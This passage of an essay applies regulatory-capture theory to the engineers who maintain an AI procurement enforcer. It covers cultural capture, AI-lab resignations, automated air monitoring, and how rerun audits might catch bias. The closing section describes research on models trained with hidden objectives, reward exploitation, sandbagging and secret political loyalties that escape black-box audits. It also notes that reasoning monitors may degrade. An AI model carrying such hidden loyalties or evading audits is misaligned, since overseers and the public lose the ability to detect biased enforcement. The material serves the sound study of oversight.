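Other organisations relied on NIST in turn. FCW reported that few used the generator, because experts had long suspected it. But the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products, and said in 2013 that it had kept relying on NIST's judgment after the doubts emerged in 2007.

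The case is stronger evidence of dependence than of capture. NIST was setting a standard, not regulating the NSA, and the NSA is a government agency with its own view of the public interest. The evidence that the NSA intended to weaken the standard comes mainly from the leaked documents. The seven experts couldn't settle whether it did, because their task was to examine NIST's procedures, not the NSA's. The advisory board believed that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith, as thoroughly as the surviving records and the time allowed.

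### When influence brings useful information

Keeping interested parties away from the maintainers may leave the maintainers with worse information. Tai argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that good information is expensive to produce, and that an industry pays for it partly because it hopes to change the outcome. If a regulator shuts out all influence, its rules may match the public's values more closely but rest on worse information. The public has an interest both in rules that match its values and in rules based on good information.

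Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, modelled this formally with two kinds of lobbying. Both shift the regulator's preferences, but only one also produces information that makes a policy's effects less uncertain. Tai found that the public generally does better with a regulator who starts out tougher on the industry than the public would like, and who yields only to lobbying that brings information, than with one who shares the public's views and is immune to influence. For example, if such lobbying usually moves a rule ten points in the industry's favour, a regulator who starts ten points too strict will end up in about the right place and know more than before.

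Tai calls this "harnessing" and supports it with a few American cases. In 1984, for example, Congress added "hammer" provisions to hazardous waste law. These were default policies that would apply if the regulator missed its deadline for writing a rule. In the cases he studied, a tougher starting point was followed by more information from industry and a final rule further from what industry wanted. These cases illustrate the idea but are too few to show how often it would work.

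McCarty's model seems to imply the opposite, since the firm in it invests less when the agency's aims differ from its own. Tai notes that McCarty and the legal scholar Dorit Reiss both see a benefit in friendly regulators, because an industry shares more when it expects good treatment. Tai instead attributes this sharing to the industry's ability to make an unfriendly policy friendlier. Which view is right may depend on how the information would affect the firm that provides it. A contractor will gladly open its records to show that the enforcer penalised it unfairly, but it won't volunteer records that would help train the system to catch it.

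For maintainers, then, Tai's argument holds best when the enforcer is too strict. Suppose the procurement system flags every bid that is 15% below the expected cost. Builders who use prefabricated parts complain that their costs really are lower, and hand over invoices and site logs to prove it. The engineers compare these with finished buildings, find that the builders are right and adjust the system. The builders have influenced enforcement for their own benefit, but the public gets cheaper schools. If the engineers had refused to meet any builder, they might have kept a bad rule for years.

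The argument fails if the engineers can't check what the builders give them, as NIST's staff struggled to do with the NSA's advice. It also fails if the builders can get the same change by befriending the engineers, because the builders then have no reason to pay for evidence. And it is little help with wrongful clearances. The engineers will have to look for those on their own or learn about them from rival bidders, journalists and residents.

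A strict starting point can also favour large firms. A big contractor can afford the surveys and lawyers needed to win an exception, while a newcomer may have to follow the strict rule. The result could look much like the mix of lenient and tough checks that established firms prefer. The engineers could avoid some of this by applying each exception to every firm in the same situation, whether or not that firm had paid for the evidence. But contractors would then have less reason to pay for evidence, because it would also help their rivals.

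## Shared outlook, status and social ties

An engineer can refuse every bribe and check every figure that builders send her, and still treat them leniently because she has come to see their work as they do. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture, meaning influence that works through unstated shared understandings. Through such influence, an industry can get much of what it would otherwise have to buy, while the official sincerely believes she is serving the public.

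### American bank regulators before 2008

In the two decades before the financial crisis, US banking agencies mostly gave the banks what they wanted. In 1992, for instance, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over her credit card's late fees, which she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant the fees had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business because the state was lenient. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and ruled for the bank.

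Traditional capture theorists would look for financial motives behind such decisions, and Kwak finds some evidence of them. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. The Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from the firms it supervised and seems to have courted those firms by promising lax regulation.

Kwak thinks material self-interest explains too little of regulatory capture. If officials sometimes act on their own ideas of good policy, the source of those ideas also needs explaining. ProMarket, introducing an interview with Kwak, noted that there was no evidence that industry groups had paid the regulators or that the regulators had knowingly acted against the public. Many of them seem to have believed that free financial markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get.

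When the OCC proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the OCC kept the core of it. Kwak wanted to know how regulators could be so wrong, and why their mistakes favoured the banks.

He doesn't claim culture was the main cause. Academic finance seemed to support deregulation, conservative think tanks promoted it, and presidents from Reagan onwards appointed officials who already believed in it. Culture and self-interest can also work together, because a regulator who hopes to work for a bank one day will feel less torn about helping banks if she believes they do good.

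### Identity, status and relationships

According to Kwak, regulators are more likely to side with people they consider part of their own group, people of high status, and people they know.

Suppose the procurement authority's vendor proposes an update to the AI enforcer. The system currently flags any bid that names a rival bidder as a subcontractor. Builders say this arrangement is normal in a small country with few specialist firms. Bid-riggers also use it to pay a rival for losing. The test results are mixed, but the update would remove many false alarms. One of the engineers sincerely thinks the update improves the system, and she may be right.

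She might think so partly because of who is on each side. In experiments that Kwak cites, people were more generous and trusting towards members of their own group, even when the researchers had formed the groups at random. Trainees in a Swiss army officer programme trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff from the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, who replied, "No, I'm one of you," and then named the bank regulator they worked for.

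The engineer probably doesn't think of herself as a builder. But the vendor's staff write the same sort of code and complain about the same bugs as she does, while the residents who warn about bid-rigging are strangers to her. She will also like the update better if she sees her job as making procurement efficient than if she sees it as guarding public money, though in both cases she wants cheap, sound schools.

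Status leads people to defer to those they admire, even on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and the stars received better offers in a bargaining game. Before 2008 the banks had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel prizewinners in economics championed efficient markets. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of the banks' new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory with famous supporters.

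The engineer faces a similar choice if the people who built the underlying model recommend the update and she can't reproduce their analysis. She can reasonably trust them about the model. They have no special knowledge of builders' cartels, but she may defer to them on that as well, and agreeing with them lets her feel that she belongs among people who understand the latest systems.

Relationships matter because people dislike disappointing someone they will meet again. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived, and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak, who attended a similar briefing, adds that the only material benefit was cookies. Such sympathy could help any side, but industry meets regulators more often. In early 2011, the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said that probably over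 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months were with large institutions and corporations.

The engineer at the procurement authority talks to the vendor's support team every Monday and has met the residents' group once. If she blocks the update, Monday's call will be unpleasant. She gives the vendor's evidence the benefit of the doubt, although nobody on the call has offered her anything and she would be offended if they did.

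### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Most of the experiments that Kwak cites did not involve regulators. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) surveyed regulators at the two Dutch authorities that supervise banks, insurers, pension funds and financial markets. About half of Dutch supervisors come from the financial industry. The analysis covers 254 people, who answered anonymously. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed, for example, that criticism of the financial sector feels "like a personal insult". Other questions measured how strongly they identified with their profession as supervisors and how well they did their job.

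Supervisors scored an average of 3.2 for identification with the sector and 4.5 for identification with their profession, so the typical supervisor was not especially attached to the banks. Those who had worked longer in the industry identified with it more. Those who had served longer as supervisors also identified with it slightly more, so long service didn't seem to weaken the attachment.

Supervisors who identified more with the sector also gave themselves lower marks for performance, once Veltrop and de Haan had adjusted for other factors. A rise of one standard deviation in identification (about one point on the scale) went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in performance, or roughly 0.12 points out of 7. The link depended on professional identity. If *P* is a supervisor's identification with the profession, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect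 of identifying with the sector was:

effect on performance = −0.20 + 0.17 × *P*

The effect is −0.37 for a supervisor one standard deviation below the average on professional identity, but almost zero (−0.03) for one who is one standard deviation above it. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that authorities should encourage a strong professional identity, since they can't stop their staff from meeting bankers.

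This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Supervisors scored their own performance by guessing how their boss would rate them. The score covered things like completing assigned duties, not leniency towards banks, so a low score doesn't show that a supervisor favoured banks, and one who did might still rate herself highly. The unadjusted correlation between identification with the sector and performance was only −0.05. The negative effect emerged only after adjustments, notably for professional identity, which tended to be higher among people who identified with the sector and those who rated themselves well. A single survey also can't show which came first, since someone who is struggling as a supervisor may start to feel more at home with her old colleagues.

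Evidence from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is closer to actual decisions. In 2009 the bank asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine its supervision. According to ProMarket, he reported that a number of people there thought supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and pursued problems less forcefully as a result. Carmen Segarra, an examiner, later secretly recorded her colleagues. On one recording, her supervisor tries to talk her out of her finding that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed fired her, and she sued, alleging that it did so because of the finding. The report and the recordings are good evidence of deference, but they can't show whether it came from admiration, friendship or hope of a job.

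Keeping former bankers out would have a downside. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues point out that former bankers may help design better rules and enforce them more effectively, although their remaining ties to former colleagues may also encourage cronyism.

### Whether AI staff are more exposed

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble people in the industry and have many social ties to them, where the industry has prestige and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technical. He told ProMarket that the technology industry meets some of these conditions, because people see it as the future and struggle to judge its claims. But he added that technology firms, unlike the banks during the housing boom, often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over net neutrality.

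Recent career moves give some idea of how closely AI staff are connected. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at OpenAI, moved to its rival Anthropic because he wanted a more cautious employer, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' systems. Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that his manager at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who still works there and leads its alignment science. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of competing laboratories signed a joint letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

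A few careers and a letter don't show how small the labour market is, let alone whether it biases anyone's judgment. There is also no sign that Benton will be lenient with his old employer. He wants companies to submit to independent assessments and thinks Anthropic has avoided a worse incident partly through luck. He also vouches for his former colleagues' good intentions. His opinion is useful because he knows them far better than most people do, but an assessor who had never worked with them would find it easier to doubt them.

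The leading laboratories also have great prestige. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI one at more than $1 trillion. Engineers at a public authority may well look up to the people who build the strongest models, much as bank examiners looked up to Wall Street.

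All this would draw maintainers towards AI companies rather than the firms that their system inspects. Construction companies have no particular glamour for software engineers, who rarely meet their staff. Human inspectors can have much closer ties to the industry they inspect. In Louisiana, an employee of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Replacing such inspectors with an AI enforcer may weaken the industry's social influence on enforcement and strengthen the vendor's. That influence is then more likely to help the vendor get its tests accepted and its contract renewed than to help builders avoid penalties, unless the builders hire consultants from the maintainers' social circle.

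### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Some engineers do resist the outlook of their colleagues. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible as them.

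Coxon told Axios that he quit Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested two months later (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still has shares in OpenAI. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that it would. He did notice a sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Kwak would probably call this group identification.

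Two senior Anthropic researchers replied publicly and largely agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said, speaking for himself, that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have been more reassuring, according to Nolan. They argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time.

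David Robinson's complaint was more directly about culture. He resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his 3 October essay in The Atlantic, where he argued that AI companies were not being careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's habit of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". A week later Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, called him the latest tech employee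 to quit over AI safety.

The cases of Coxon and Robinson support the view that professional conscience can withstand money and social pressure, as does the Dutch survey. Kwak himself notes that people often join the US Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and that observers often cite it as an agency that the industries it regulates have not captured. But neither man maintained an AI enforcer, and they objected to their employers' haste, not to an outside interest's influence over their colleagues. Resignations are also a poor guide to how common resistance is, because engineers who talk themselves into approving a bad update don't announce it.

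### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, went further in October 2026 and urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to go on with work he loved. He says he is not judging those who stay, and accepts that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

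He also quotes Coxon, who said colleagues stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen. They kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. A shared outlook like this can keep people in their jobs even when they expect disaster. A public resignation might break it, and also shows outsiders that someone who saw the work up close thought it was wrong.

The main objection is that the people who leave are those most likely to have refused. Benton reports that safety researchers at AI companies also fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Suppose five of the procurement authority's twelve engineers would object to a doubtful update, and the authority picks two engineers at random to review it. The chance that at least one reviewer objects is 68%. If four of the five resign and the authority replaces them with people who would approve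 the update, the chance drops to 17%.

These numbers apply only if objections do some good. If managers always overrule the sceptics, the authority loses little when they go, and the publicity from their leaving may do more good than their staying. Bengio's case is therefore strongest where dissenters have tried and failed to change anything from inside. He also has an interest in people leaving, because he invites them to work with LawZero, the non-profit he founded, and others like it. Benton's move suggests that someone who leaves can keep using what he learned inside by becoming an independent assessor, though he too left a vacancy on the safety team.

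### Persuasion and cultural capture

Kwak has no objection to an industry trying to convince regulators with argument and evidence, but he does object to influence that comes from their relationship, such as admiration or friendship, rather than from the substance of what the industry told them. By that standard, the engineer could be captured even if she sincerely believes in the subcontractor update and sensible people could agree with her, though it may seem unfair to call this capture.

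Social influence and persuasion by evidence are distinct in principle, but Kwak concedes that they are hard to tell apart in practice, because social influence usually strengthens a belief that also has respectable reasons behind it. Psychologists can separate the two in a laboratory, but he thinks this is unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. It may be more practical for software, where the authority could give the same update and test results to an engineer who doesn't know who proposed the update. If she rejects an update that her colleague accepted, something other than the evidence probably persuaded the colleague, although two competent people can also disagree.

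Even a clear answer wouldn't establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which also requires that the interest group intended the result and acted to bring it about. Kwak accepts that cultural capture doesn't always meet their definition. His chapter treats it partly as a strategy that an industry might consciously adopt, but he told ProMarket that it was "an outcome more than a strategy".

Suppose the vendor's managers flatter the authority's engineers by inviting them to private briefings with famous researchers and giving them a prize for innovation, and one manager writes in an internal email that this will make the engineers less fussy about updates. That is intent and action, even though no engineer takes a bribe. Now suppose instead that the engineers and the vendor's staff simply went to the same university and like one another. The authority might approve the same update, and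 the public might lose just as much, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard this is bias, not capture, because nobody arranged it. It would come closer to capture if the vendor noticed the friendships and began to send the engineers' old classmates to present its weakest proposals.

The other difficulty is establishing what the public interest required. Kwak doubts that financial deregulation as a whole qualifies as strict capture, because much of it was open to reasonable dispute at the time. The founding rules may not settle the question either. For example, a procurement statute that bans collusion doesn't settle whether naming a rival as a subcontractor is a sign of it. An investigator could prove that the vendor deliberately won over the engineers and still be unable to show that the update was wrong.

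How the engineers respond to new evidence may be more revealing. Suppose a court convicts a cartel that used exactly these subcontracts to pay off losing bidders. An engineer who accepted the update because of the test results should want to re-examine it, while one who accepted it to stay in good standing with people she admires has a reason to explain the case away. Kwak observes that a regulator who sells her decisions will switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted an idea for its prestige may respond to neither money nor argument. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change.

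## Whether technical opacity makes capture easier

Technical opacity is the difficulty of telling why a system decides as it does, or what an update changed. It should help anyone who wants to secretly bias an AI enforcer, because few people can inspect an engineer's work and nobody can fully explain what it does. But a human inspector's reasoning is hidden too, and an auditor can have software judge the same bid twice with no memory of the first time, which a human can't do. Whether the opacity or the repeatable testing matters more depends mostly on how often a bias acts and on who may test the system.

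### Three kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three reasons people can't understand the systems that filter their spam, score their credit or flag their card payments as fraud. A company or state may keep the workings secret. People may lack the technical skill to make sense of them. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, so that even an expert with full access struggles to follow how the system reached an answer.

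Deliberate secrecy would protect a captured engineer from outsiders such as residents, losing bidders and journalists. The procurement authority has decent reasons for some of it, since a contractor who knew exactly how low a bid must be for the system to flag it would bid a euro more. Secrecy doesn't protect the engineer from the authority, which can ask to see the system, unless the vendor treats its model as a trade secret and refuses to show it to its own customer.

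Opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill protects a captured engineer from people who have access but can't use it, such as the authority's director, the lawyers who approved the specification or a judge hearing an appeal, but not from colleagues who have the skill. The authority could also reduce this kind of opacity by hiring people with that skill, as NIST's advisers told NIST to do after it deferred to the NSA on elliptic curves.

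Complexity can hide what a captured engineer has done from everyone, including her colleagues, but only for some kinds of change. A reviewer who sees a new name on the exemption list or a new sentence in the system prompt can tell roughly what it is for, but can't do this with several billion changed weights. The engineer who changed the weights can't read them either, and the contractor who paid her has no good way to check that the change works except to submit a bid and see how it is treated.

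### The argument that capture gets easier

Anyone who wants lenient treatment from an AI enforcer has fewer people to win over. At the procurement authority, three of the twelve engineers might be enough: one to make a change, one to review it and one to run the tests.

A single change to the system affects every bid from then on, until someone removes it. A corrupt inspector can be lenient only with the bids that reach her desk, and she stops when she retires.

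Outsiders also can't tell how the model was changed. A losing bidder sees only a rejection and perhaps a paragraph of reasons. Even if the authority published the model's weights, hardly anyone could say what last month's update had done.

Finally, a bias can pass as a technical fix. Engineers adjust such systems all the time, and a change that favours someone will often also have a respectable purpose, such as reducing false alarms. Whoever discovers the bias still has to show that it wasn't an honest mistake or a defensible judgment. This makes it particularly hard to prove intent, which Carpenter and Moss require for capture. This difficulty also fits McCarty's result that regulation favours the firm more as the subject being regulated gets more complex.

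The claims about numbers and reach hold for almost any centralised software. The claim that outsiders can't read the change is weaker than it sounds, because they may be able to detect it from its results. A change that affects every case leaves evidence in every case, and people can count the decisions even if they can't explain them. Anyone trying to capture the staff therefore wants a bias that affects enough cases to be worth obtaining but too few for auditors to notice.

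### The argument that capture gets harder

An inspector who waves through a friend's bid can always say that it looked sound to her, and she may believe it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) made this point about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Discrimination is illegal, but human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often find it extraordinarily hard to detect. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are also opaque, even mathematically, but think they can make discrimination easier to prove.

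The same reasoning applies to capture. An auditor can take a bid that the system rejected, change only the bidder's name to that of a well-connected contractor, and run it again. If the bid now passes, the name made the difference. An auditor can't test a human inspector as reliably, because she might notice that the two files match and then be on her best behaviour.

The auditor can also keep the old version of the system, run last year's tenders through both versions and list every bid whose result changed. This lets her see whether an update helped one group of firms without understanding the system's weights. She can't do the same with human inspectors, because there is no earlier version of them to test.

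In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues added that algorithms require much more specificity than is usually possible when people decide. Someone has to choose the data and what the system should predict, and an investigator can examine those choices if the institution kept a record of them. The earlier article warns that the benefits depend on appropriate requirements. An authority that deletes old versions, or lets nobody else run the current one, keeps the system opaque and loses those benefits.

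An auditor investigating discrimination usually knows which attributes to vary, such as race or sex, because the law names them. In a capture investigation, the auditor may not know which firm paid, or whether the favour depends on the firm's name at all. But only a limited number of firms bid for public contracts, so the auditor could try each name in turn.

The maintainer may also be unable to produce the bias that an interest wants. xAI's edits to Grok's instructions in July 2025, for instance, moved some of its political answers one way and the rest the other way. Developers with legitimate aims have similar trouble. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A bias that an engineer trains into a model may also disappear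 when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

A contractor may need to make only a narrow change. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave several models a hidden loyalty to one politician. The loyalty usually appeared in the circumstances they had chosen and hardly ever elsewhere. The models were fairly small, and the researchers did not test whether the loyalty would survive years of updates. Still, their results make it hard to rely on tampering being clumsy.

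### Comparing the risks of exposure

Some invented numbers show how the two arguments can both be right. Suppose that a large country employs 1,200 inspectors, and that an interest needs all of them to go easy on its members. Each has a 0.5% chance of exposing the scheme, whether by reporting it, boasting about it or sending a message to the wrong person. If *n* people take part, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

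1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that at least one person exposes the scheme is 99.8% with 1,200 inspectors and 1.5% with three maintainers. Each maintainer would have to be about 87% likely to expose it for winning over the maintainers to be as risky as winning over the inspectors.

Suppose an auditor picks 500 past bids at random and runs each twice, changing only the bidder's name. If the bias alters 2% of outcomes, the chance of detecting it in at least one pair is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If it alters one outcome in 10,000, the chance is only about 5%. Including the risk that one of the three engineers talks would raise the total chance of detection to about 6%. To have a 95% chance of finding such a rare bias, the auditor would need about 30,000 pairs.

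Whether a rare bias is worth paying for depends on what the enforcer does. The procurement authority receives 10,000 tenders a year, so a bias that alters one outcome in 10,000 would change about one decision a year. If that decision awards a €50 million road contract, the contractor gains a great deal, whereas the same bias in a system that handles parking fines would save someone only a small sum.

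The calculation for the inspectors makes human inspectorates look safer than they are, because it assumes that the interest needs to win over every inspector. A contractor that builds roads in one region may need only the ten inspectors who read its bids, and the chance of exposure would then be about 5%. Winning over the chief inspector who assigns the files might be enough.

It also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. Inspectors who fear the same boss may all keep quiet, in which case having many of them adds little risk. Engineers who share a room may all talk once one does. If each person's 0.5% risk is annual, the three maintainers face a 14% chance of exposure over ten years, or more if some leave and their replacements have to join the scheme.

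The rerun calculation assumes that the auditor can run the version that decides real cases. An auditor who relied on xAI's incomplete public copy of Grok's prompt, for example, would have tested the wrong system. If nobody outside the team can run the enforcer, no reruns are possible, and the chance of exposing even the crudest bias falls to 1.5%.

The auditor must also vary the right detail. If the favour depends on something other than the bidder's name, swapping names won't reveal it, however many swaps the auditor tries. And the system must treat a test like a real case.

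The sums also leave out chance, since an AI model may give different answers to the same question on different runs. If 1% of pairs differ by chance, 500 pairs will produce about five differences without any bias. A 2% bias would still be obvious, because it would add about ten more, all in the same firm's favour. But in 30,000 pairs, a bias of one in 10,000 would add only three differences to about 300 accidental ones. To tell the biased differences from the accidental ones, the auditor would have to switch off the randomness or rerun every suspicious pair many times.

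### China's automatic air monitors

China provides some of the best evidence on what happens when a machine replaces officials who have a reason to cheat. Its central government relied on cities to report their own air pollution, then started an automatic monitoring programme in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) combines 654 comparisons of the pollution that cities reported just before and just after each switched to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. Actual pollution doesn't rise by a third overnight, so the old figures had been too low. If the new readings were right, the cities had been leaving out about a quarter of their PM10 (35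 units in every 135).

Greenstone and colleagues found that the under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. They had presumably bought too few while they believed the old figures.

City leaders still had a motive to cheat after monitoring was automated, because their careers depended partly on clean air. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes official reports of local staff physically interfering with the automatic stations, which the cities' own environmental bureaus maintained. In 2016 the central government therefore transferred maintenance of nearly 1,500 stations from the cities to six private firms. It chose which firm would serve each city and paid the firms itself, so that no city would be paying its own monitor.

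This made the six firms responsible for maintaining an automated system that measured the cities' performance. Cities could not pay the firms for that work but could hire them for other work, such as running extra monitoring stations in industrial zones. After the reform, the chance that a city had a contract in any given quarter with the firm that ran its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. In 2015, the average chance across all six firms had been 12.5%. Fisman, Wang and Ye found the rise in cities whose party secretary was young enough to be promoted, but found no effect where he was too old.

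Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, but satellite measurements of the same areas did not change significantly. These cities also penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, although penalties for noise and water pollution there stayed much the same. By a rough estimate, the real improvement in the more polluted cities that signed contracts was 65–130% smaller than the average gain from automatic monitoring.

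This is probably the closest researchers have come to observing the capture of people who maintain an automated enforcer. The match is imperfect because an air monitor only measures, and someone else decides whom to punish. The capture also served local governments rather than an industry, though Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for other interests. The method was ordinary material capture. Experts could understand the stations, but the central government had outsourced the work because it lacked the staff to run so many of them.

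Yang (2026), discussing *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, doubts that the evidence proves collusion. The satellite figures are averages over a radius of ten kilometres, so if a city moved its dirtiest activities from beside the station to a few kilometres away, the station would record cleaner air while the satellite average stayed the same. The contracts may also have an innocent explanation, because a firm that already works in a city is easier to deal with and perhaps cheaper. The contracts were also fairly small, and a firm caught cheating could lose its much larger business with the central government.

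Yang also points to a case in which the maintainers evidently did take part. In 2018 the authorities in Linfen, Shanxi province, detained 16 people for tampering that had cut the readings of the city's stations by 30–50%. Those detained included environmental officials and employees of the firm that maintained the stations. A court sentenced the former head of the city's environmental bureau to two years in prison, and the firm lost its licence to do the work.

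Even so, Yang thinks that the 2016 reform helped by making manipulation more expensive, because a city that once tampered for nothing now had to award a real contract. Before automation, officials concealed about a quarter of the PM10. The later distortion was at most about 5%, and only in cities that hired their monitor. The two studies used different methods, so this comparison is crude, but it suggests that automation made cheating harder without ending it.

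Outsiders can sometimes spot tampering without inspecting the equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for American pollution monitors that tended to stop recording when the air was likely to be bad. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Investigators can use these patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns don't prove intent, since monitors also break down for innocent reasons.

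In both countries, researchers needed something to compare the monitors with. Fisman, Wang and Ye used satellites, and Mu, Rubin and Zou used pollution alerts. The nearest equivalent for a procurement system might be the finished buildings. If firms that the system scored as safe keep delivering schools with cracked walls, something is wrong, whatever the engineers say about the model.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

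A hidden bias is harder to find in a language model than in an air monitor, because the model can answer almost any question, while the monitor has one output that anyone can check by measuring the air. Researchers have studied how much harder it is by planting biases in models and asking others to look for them.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, without telling the teams what it was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. The teams did not all have the same access to the model. Lamerton and Roger note that tools for examining a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

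People who can only talk to a model may do worse. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. The agent could talk to a model at length before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

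With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to generate a wide range of prompts, raised this to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all the tools was 22%. Tools for examining the models' internals helped on some of the easier ones but never matched the best conversational tools, and they sometimes made the results worse by giving the agent false leads.

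One of the planted behaviours resembled the favouritism a contractor might want. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this in ordinary conversation, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. With a better way of generating conversations, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

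These success rates may be too low for late 2026, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through a narrow burst of extra training, which may make it easier to find than one that developed gradually. They also found that confirming a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. An auditor of a procurement system has an advantage because she knows roughly what to suspect, namely that somebody has made the system lenient towards a bidder.

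Lamerton and Roger's results limit that advantage. Auditors who could only question the study's models missed the hidden loyalty when they didn't know which politician it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. A check of the training data did find suspicious examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. If the same is true of AI enforcers, an auditor who can see the training data may learn more than one who can only question the system.

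Better tools for reading models might eventually remove much of the opacity that complexity causes, but they have not done so yet. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described a similar, earlier shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

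Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has been more productive. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool for this, and the company now bases some monitors of its own products on such tools. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The alternative is to read what the model writes about its own reasoning, but that may be getting less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

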